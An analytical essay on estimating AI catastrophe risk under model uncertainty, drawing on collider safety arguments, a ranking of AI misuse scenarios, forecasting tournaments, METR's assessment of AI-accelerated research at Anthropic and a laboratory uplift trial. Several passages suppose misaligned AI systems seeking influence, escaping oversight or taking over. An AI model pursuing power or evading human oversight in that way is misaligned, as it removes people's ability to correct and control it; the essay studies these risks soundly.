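"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail. First, the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Second, the theory may be adequate but the model built on it too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Third, the theory and the model may both be adequate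 but the calculation wrong.

Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues (1999) considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter, and put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

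Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so this evidence would look much the same if such collisions were dangerous. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

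Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, could be at most 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, which they considered a generous assumption, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

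A physicist might reply that if the safety report is flawed, people are back to whatever they believed before reading it, which could be far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues are open to such an argument but want someone to make it.

They also praise the collider's safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano (2008) for using several lines of reasoning. Giddings and Mangano first argue that any black holes would evaporate. If that is wrong, they argue, black holes stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have shown their effects. If that is wrong too, they point to dense stars that still exist, although such black holes would have consumed them long ago. Each argument covers part of the risk that the previous one is wrong. Using several arguments also helps with AI risks, provided that the arguments are independent. If two forecasts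 both assume that AI systems will be obedient, both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small is almost no help in deciding how worried to be, because the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is much larger.

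### How often do arguments fail?

The failure rate is the least certain number in this reasoning. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues took this as evidence that the chance of a serious flaw in a paper is above 1 in 1,000.

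That inference is open to several objections, some of which they raise themselves. The data come from biomedicine, and physics may be less prone to error. Only 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional errors, so part of the rate reflects misconduct. But journals retract a paper only if somebody notices a serious flaw, which suggests that the true rate is higher. Evidence on arithmetic errors also suggests a higher rate. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill a patient, and about 11% of the statistical results in a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

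A harder problem is that these rates are for ordinary papers and calculations, and experts presumably check a report on whether an experiment could destroy the planet more carefully than most. In the case of the collider in New York, experts still missed a real flaw for five years, but the estimated risk remained tiny when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. If P(flawed) includes mistakes like that one, P(X | flawed) has to be correspondingly small, because both estimates must cover the same kinds of error.

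Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their first example falls from one in a million to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

Another worry is that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to taking AI warnings seriously, which is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify any precaution. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

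That reply is right about the objection, but it also means that the collider case applies only partly to AI. The Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophe were mostly above 10%, and a one in a thousand chance of error would hardly change them. The correction is important for AI because the chance of error is much greater. No theory of AI progress has passed anything like the tests that particle physics has.

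General doubt about a model is not enough to reverse a ranking, however. Suppose the planner gives M1 80%, has no rival model in mind, and guesses that each scenario has a 10% chance if M1 is wrong. The estimates become 5.2% for A, 4.4% for C and 2.8% for B. The order is the same as under M1, but misuse (A) is now less than twice as likely as loss of control (B), down from four times, because the scenario with the lowest estimate gains most in proportion. To reverse the order, the planner needs a reason to think that a lower-ranked scenario would be more likely than a higher-ranked one if M1 is wrong, as M2 provides for loss of control.

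### A ranking of misuse scenarios

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) is a real example of a ranking within a baseline. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation that published the report, dates it 14 October 2024 in its citation entry and 6 November 2024 on its publications page. Martin probably wrote most of it in 2023, since it refers to AutoGPT, an early AI agent, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded that year.

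The report covers catastrophes that result from people's decisions about how to use AI, and excludes those in which AI systems act against their operators. The baseline is a world ten to twenty years ahead and rests on two assumptions. The first is that AI advances over years, slowly enough that the main actors are still people and organisations using AI. The second is that the systems are obedient enough, or have little enough autonomy, that misalignment does not overshadow misuse. This baseline is close to M1.

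Martin saw some early support for these assumptions. Alignment techniques seemed to make AI systems reasonably reliable, and the general-purpose tools companies were releasing showed no substantial agency or tendency to seek power. The point about agency is out of date, because AI systems now routinely carry out long tasks as agents.

Martin gave each of 13 scenarios two scores from 1 to 10. Plausibility is how likely the scenario is compared with the others, given the baseline. Severity is how likely it is to end in an existential catastrophe if it happens, with 10 meaning certainty. These are seven of them:

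| Scenario | What happens | Category | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War | The US and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones | War | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm from an automated system leads to nuclear war | War | 5 | 7 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups obtain cheap weapons of mass destruction | Decay | 5 | 8 |
| Misaligned Metrics | Unreliable AI spreads through the economy and government | Decay | 7 | 2 |
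| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or political influence | Totalitarianism | 6 | 4 |
| Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology with AI persuasion | Totalitarianism | 3 | 5 |
| 2084 | China conquers the world with AI-designed weapons | Totalitarianism | 2 | 6 |

Martin concluded that war was the biggest threat overall, arguing that new technologies have often proved destructive in wars, that the routes to mass death are well understood, and that some of the necessary technology seems close.

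The scores alone do not put war first. The Visigoths scenario is as plausible as Catalytic Conflict and more severe, so it ranks higher however the two scores are combined. It is more plausible than the 60 Second War but less severe, so which of those two ranks higher depends on how the scores are combined. Multiplying them would give the Visigoths 40 and the two wars 36 and 35, but the products mean little because, as Martin explains, the plausibility scores are ordinal, so a 5 is more plausible than a 4 by some unstated amount. Martin also accepts that the Visigoths scenario may be comparable to war, and notes that the two have a lot in common. War ranks first because of a judgement about war as a category, supported by reasons other than the scores.

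Martin acknowledges in the introduction that the likelihood ratings depend on the baseline, and in the appendix that they leave out uncertainty of the kind "what if we're just basically wrong about this", which still matters. Martin gives much more attention to doubts within the baseline, listing ten developments that could change the priority of different weapons technologies. For example, if a shortage of data holds back AI models of biology, AI-designed bioweapons would move from a near-term risk to a long-term one.

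Martin's report suggests that a different world model would change the order. Martin writes that totalitarian scenarios become more worrying if AI progress is very fast and the systems are aligned, because whoever controls the first such system could take over easily. Many of the war scenarios instead need either slow progress or very fast weapons research, so that there is time to build the weapons. Martin considers very fast progress with aligned systems unlikely, but in the running example a model with a 20% probability was enough to reverse the order, so an unlikely model could still change the ranking. No one can calculate a threshold from Martin's scores, because averaging over models requires probabilities and the scores are only ordinal.

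The report excludes the risk of a takeover by many AI systems that had learned to seek influence, the second scenario in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. Yet Martin says this scenario would score about 4 for plausibility, the same as the 60 Second War, even in a world where alignment is going fairly well. Martin adds that misaligned AI plausibly accounts for most of the total existential risk.

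So the claim that war comes first is narrow. War seems to deserve the most attention among catastrophes caused by human misuse, if AI advances gradually and mostly does what people want. Citing the claim to show that war is a bigger AI risk than loss of control would contradict its author. Someone relying on a summary could easily make this mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* makes clear that the subject is misuse and calls war "perhaps the most concerning" kind, but it does not mention that the ratings assume gradual progress.

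### Survival stories and incomplete lists

The "other" term in the formula stands for models that, unlike Martin's baseline, nobody has written down. A recent dispute in the journal *Philosophy of AI* shows how hard it is to deal with such models.

Cappelen and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, which they define loosely enough to include a permanent loss of human autonomy. Earlier writers had mostly told stories about how this might happen. Cappelen and colleagues turned the question round and asked how humanity might survive. They found four main "survival stories":

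- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If these four stories describe the only ways to survive, humanity is doomed only when all four fail. The probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think that the most optimistic of these views is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%.

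They also consider someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and report that the probability of doom is then roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.316. This mistake does not affect their conclusion, but it is the sort of calculation error that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. Suppose there are many superhuman AI systems that people cannot control, and most have goals that conflict with human ones. Humanity might still survive because whenever one system tried to take over, the others would stop it. This story involves neither a plateau nor alignment, and it fits poorly under oversight because people are not detecting or disabling anything. An estimate of the probability of doom that omits this story is too high.

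The obvious fix is to add a fifth story called "other". Cappelen and colleagues mention this option but see no obvious reason why it would prove the strongest optimists right. The arithmetic supports this view. For the person who puts the risk at 6.25%, a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would lower the risk to 5%, and even one with a 90% chance would leave it above 0.6%.

Dung objects that a catch-all makes the list logically complete without improving the estimate. People cannot judge the probability of "everything we have not thought of" when they have no idea what it contains. The problem also arises within a category. If the oversight category is defined to include worlds in which AI systems restrain one another, but the person making the estimate never pictured such a world, the estimate is still wrong.

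Dung proposes using survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk, because overlooking a way to survive can only make the risk look too high. Stories of destruction set a lower bound, because overlooking a way to perish makes it look too low. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This check is useful, but the bounds account only for omitted stories. Someone who is far too confident in alignment will get an "upper bound" that is too low, however many survival stories they list.

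Others in the dispute had different concerns. Vredenburgh welcomed the starting point, arguing that assuming doom makes it easier to classify the ways of avoiding it. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argued that Cappelen and colleagues had not shown that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Adding stories to the list would not resolve that disagreement, which is about a probability already in the list.

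A ranking of scenarios can omit a scenario or a world model. A missing scenario might belong at the top, as the 20% that survey respondents gave to "other scenarios" suggests, but adding it would not change the order of those already listed, whereas adding a missing world model could. Suppose the planner gives 80% to M1, 10% to M2 and 10% to models nobody has described. The two known models contribute 3.5 percentage points to the probability of A, 2.8 to B and 2.6 to C, and the unknown models could add anything from 0 to 10 points to each. Loss of control (B) would overtake misuse (A) if it were more than seven percentage points more likely than misuse under the unknown models. The planner would have to describe at least one of those models to judge whether it is.

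## How often the assumptions behind AI forecasts have failed

In the running example, loss of control (B) ranks first whenever the planner gives M1, the model of gradual progress and mostly obedient systems, a probability below 85%. Nobody can check M1 directly yet because it describes the future. But M1 makes assumptions about how fast AI improves, and its figure for misuse depends on how much AI helps people who want to cause harm. Forecasters have made similar assumptions before, and events have tested some of them.

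### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts in relevant fields. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of discussion, which the organisers designed to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

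The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Longterm Wiki gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and reports that debate hardly narrowed the gap. An eightfold difference is large enough to change a ranking. Under M2 (rapid progress, weak control), dividing the 20% probability of loss of control by eight gives 2.5%, which is below misuse (A) at 3%.

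In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and would be answered by 2030, though most have not been answered yet.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how much probability each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

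| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The assumption that failed was a parameter, the pace of progress. The questions did not cover causes, so the scores cannot show whether anyone also assumed the wrong structure. Correcting the pace would move loss of control up a ranking and move down those of Martin's war scenarios that depend on slow progress.

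How strongly these results favour the experts' view of AI progress depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the whole set about a 0.2% chance under the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% under the superforecasters', so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the same improvements in AI models raised all four scores. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. Scoring more questions that depend on the same cause would add little evidence.

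Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So a planner can't correct for the errors on AI by assuming that forecasters always expect too little change.

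Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe. The experts' better results on AI milestones are therefore weak grounds for preferring their 3% estimate to the superforecasters' 0.38%, since someone can predict test scores accurately and still misjudge whether people will keep control of AI systems.

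### Survey dates that move

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two large surveys that asked AI researchers when AI will reach human level. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains part of the change.

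The wording of the question matters even more. The 2023 survey also asked about the "full automation of labour", and the median date was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The two targets sound similar, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Different framings of the same target also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet.

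The forecast date is a parameter, and it moved closer to the present. But the effect of wording suggests that many respondents may not have had a settled date in mind, which is a different problem. An analyst could have used the same survey to build a baseline on either 2047 or 2116.

An earlier date would affect a ranking that covers a fixed period, such as the years up to 2035, because more of the risk from highly capable AI would fall within that period. Loss of control and concentration of power would both move up relative to harms that existing systems can already cause, such as fraud.

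Forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033, though the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compared the computing power available for AI with that of the human brain, put the median around 2050. Analysts who used newer trends in models of this type got dates around 2030.

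Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. That warning weakens their case, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watched the same AI models come out, and if they overreacted, they probably overreacted together.

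Older forecasts erred in the other direction, predicting AI too early. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions in 2015 and found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. The data were limited, but they are a reason not to conclude from the recent shift that AI always arrives earlier than forecast.

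### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a mechanism, whereas a survey gives only a date. In the scenario, AI systems do more and more of the AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed up the research further. Whether this loop is strong enough to matter is a structural question.

One measure used in AI forecasts illustrates the difference between a wrong number and a wrong structure. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human professional. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. For AI models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

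In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Getting from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, which would take 21 months at the old rate and ten and a half at the new one. That correction is large, but it changes only a parameter of the forecast.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 7 months, then the second takes 6.3 months and the third about 5.7. Infinitely many doublings would take 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity in less than six years. A curve with a constant doubling time never does, however short that time is. The early data would look almost the same in both cases, since a handful of noisy measurements can hardly distinguish 7, 6.3 and 5.7 from a constant 6.3. An infinite value is impossible, so a model of this form also needs an account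 of what eventually slows the growth.

Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over forecasts of rapid AI progress. Critics argue that progress would slow early, either because returns to research diminish or because hardware, data and theoretical insight limit progress even when AI does the research. On that view, a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from AI far beyond human ability. Others reply that very capable systems would find ways around these bottlenecks. Sarma and colleagues add that outside researchers had not systematically tried to replicate the influential models or test them against alternative assumptions.

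In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a revised forecasting model whose target was AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by then. A later date would lower loss of control in a ranking of risks over the next few years, but not necessarily in one over the century. The change of date alone does not show whether the earlier forecast relied on a wrong number or a wrong causal link.

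Less than a year later, new evidence from inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, pointed back toward faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that progress was several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline.

### A missing feedback loop

METR (2026) had already found that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July AI models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

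To measure the acceleration, METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. Anthropic had the right to redact the findings and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

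Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. An index that combines many test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When all developers' AI models are included, the figure is 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its AI models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

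The lower end of these ranges is largely consistent with gradual progress. Even a true doubling would not by itself refute the structure of M1, because an analyst could put a higher growth rate into the same model. The cause of the acceleration matters more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make an AI model, does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the guess is right, a model without the feedback loop has the wrong structure.

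Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster research would have to be for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She assumes progress comes from two sources, more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only methods sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

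Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with output equal to the square root of their product. Tripling output with computing power held constant then takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as research advances, so the help from AI must keep growing to sustain the new pace. She arrives at a very uncertain estimate of a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

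The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If experiments counted for two-thirds and labour for one-third, the required increase would be the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times before allowing for harder ideas. A sceptic could argue in reverse that if nobody's work is going 20 times as fast, either AI is not the main cause or progress has not doubled. Outsiders cannot settle this while the most informative evidence is secret.

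People close to the subject had also expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

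If the feedback is real, loss of control moves up the ranking unless methods for controlling AI improve just as quickly. Concentration of power is harder to place. It falls slightly in the running example because M2 combines rapid progress with weak control. But Martin argued that rapid progress with obedient systems would favour whoever controls the first ones, and neither M1 nor M2 covers that case.

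### A trial with laboratory novices

The clearest failure in the opposite direction concerns misuse. Many analysts worry that AI could teach untrained people to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that assumption in a physical laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA,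 and producing a harmless virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did 5 of the 76 without it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare this result with forecasts that they had collected beforehand from 77 people:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
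| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts of the trial's result. Superforecasters made the most accurate ones, although they had done worse than experts on the AI milestones in the 2022 tournament. Both superforecaster results are consistent with a habit of expecting modest effects from AI, which would lead to accurate forecasts for this trial but underestimates of AI test scores.

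The trial clearly contradicts only one of the two assumptions in the table. Novices succeeded much less often than expected, with or without AI. The planners had also assumed that AI would roughly double the success rate. The observed ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 73% chance of detecting even a threefold increase in the odds of success, which is about what the planners had assumed.

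Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and people with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Judged by the numbers alone, the forecasts failed because their parameters were wrong. Another possible explanation is that their structure was wrong, because forecasters reasoned from high scores on biology tests to success in the lab and left out the steps in between. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the forecasters' omission of hands-on skills can't explain everything, because novices without AI were much better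 at growing cells than the planners had expected.

The result moves misuse down slightly. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. If every path to misuse in the running example depended on untrained people making viruses, the same one-third cut would lower A from 4% to 2.7% under M1, below concentration of power at 3%. Since A also covers war and attacks by skilled groups, the real change should be smaller.

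Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The participants were mostly undergraduates with a few hours of training in using AI, and the AI models are now more than a year old. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attempt harder. The forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak would be 0.7%.

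### From a track record to a probability

These cases cannot provide a failure rate for AI forecasts. The tournament's organisers fixed its questions in advance, but the other cases drew attention partly because their results surprised people. The cases are also not separate trials of the same kind, since most of the errors about pace reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of AI models since 2022. Still, that surprise was large enough that anyone who is 90% confident in gradual progress now needs a strong argument for that confidence.

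Doubt about the pace of progress is only part of what the planner needs. M2 requires both rapid progress and weak control, and none of these cases tests control. The probability of M2 is therefore the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the chance of weak control if progress is rapid. For the moment, suppose that a world of rapid progress and obedient systems has the same scenario probabilities as M1. The order then depends on both factors:

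| Chance of rapid progress | Chance of weak control if rapid | Probability of M2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | A, C, B |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | B, A, C |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | A, B, C |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | A, C, B |

If a planner seriously doubts that the control methods work, doubling the chance of rapid progress moves loss of control from last place to first. The order stays the same if the planner trusts those methods. Two people can therefore accept the whole record on the pace of AI progress and still rank the scenarios differently.

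The simplifying assumption is also doubtful. If rapid progress with obedient systems raised the probability of concentrated power (C) from 3% to 10%, an invented figure, C would come first in the second row with 5.8%, ahead of B with 4.4% and A with 3.8%. Evidence that progress is faster than expected would then favour a scenario that ranks first under neither M1 nor M2.

Forecasts can also change what they predict, which makes them harder to score. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip and became a target for the whole industry. Predictions of rapid AI progress may attract money and talent that speed it up. Warnings about loss of control may make that outcome less likely, if they lead developers to take precautions that work. A scorer would then count the warning as a false alarm, although it was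 correct about what would have happened without the precautions. Forecasts that state which policies they assume are easier to judge, because a scorer can first check whether those policies were in force.

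## Combining several models

A planner who doubts the baseline can give each of several world models a probability and average their results, using the probabilities as weights. This is the Bayesian answer to deep uncertainty. Bayesians use probabilities to express degrees of belief, including beliefs about which model is right. They accept that deep uncertainty makes a decision harder, but deny that it calls for a different method. The planner should add any plausible model that is missing, and if nobody knows much about which model is right, none should get a weight close to 100%. The planner then picks the action with the lowest expected harm, as in any other decision.

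### Averaging over world models

For an action x and world models M1 to Mn, the expected harm is:

H(x) = P(M1) × H(x | M1) + … + P(Mn) × H(x | Mn)

H(x | M1) is the harm that remains after action x if M1 is right. The planner updates the weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the observed evidence under that model, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose p, the probability of M1, is 0.8, and an event occurs that had a 20% chance under M1 and a 40% chance under M2. The odds in favour of M1 fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so p falls to about 0.67.

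In the running example, the formula gives these figures for the risk left after each action:

| p | a: halves A (misuse) | b: halves B (loss of control) | r: cuts every scenario by a fifth | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.88% | 7.88% | 7.08% | a |
| 0.85 | 8.63% | 8.63% | 8.44% | r |
| 0.80 | 9.50% | 9.00% | 9.12% | b |
| 0.50 | 14.75% | 11.25% | 13.20% | b |

Action a is best when p is above about 0.90, r is best when p is between about 0.82 and 0.90, and b is best when p is below 0.82. The middle range is easy to miss if one looks only at the ranking of scenarios. Action r removes a fifth of the total risk, while a and b each remove half of one scenario's risk, so r is best when neither A nor B makes up more than 40% of the total. At p = 0.85, A and B tie for first place at about 36% each, so r removes more risk than an action aimed at either one alone.

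Besides being simple, averaging handles doubt about the weights themselves. Suppose the planner finds p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 equally plausible. Expected harm is linear in p, so averaging the results for 0.7 and 0.9 gives the result for 0.8. The planner can act on that result without a separate method for handling uncertainty about p.

The other is that every choice seems to imply a weight anyway. A government that funds a instead of r acts as if p were above 0.90, even if its officials refuse to name a number. Writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it. But this argument assumes that the government wants to minimise expected harm. A government that guards against the worst case would choose b whatever it thought p was, so its choice would not imply a weight.

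### The value of finding out

The planner can also use averaging to calculate the value of learning which model is right. At p = 0.8, she would choose b and expect a risk of 9.0%. If she could learn this before choosing, she would choose a under M1, leaving a risk of 6%, and b under M2, leaving 15%. She gives M1 a probability of 80% and M2 20%, so her expected risk would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.8%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the value of perfect information, the most that any study of the question could be worth to her.

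Real studies can be wrong. A study that identifies the right model 80% of the time, whichever model that is, would lower the expected risk to about 8.4%, which is half of the possible reduction. A study that is right 60% of the time would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Information has value only if it could change the planner's action. At p = 0.5, a study that could raise p to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3 would be worth nothing, because b is best at all three values. Perfect information is worth most at p = 0.82, where the planner is indifferent between b and r, and is worth less than 0.1 points at p = 0.99. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for the questions that would most change their minds. This is a good way to find out why people disagree, but the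 answer to such a question can change many minds without changing the best action.

Waiting for an answer can also delay action against the risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the period and the planner does nothing while she waits, an answer at p = 0.8 has to arrive within the first third of the period to be worth waiting for. She can avoid this delay by taking b now and switching to a if M1 turns out to be right, provided that b is reversible.

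### Carlsmith's argument as an interactive model

An early attempt to combine rival estimates of AI risk started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

1. People become able to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position.
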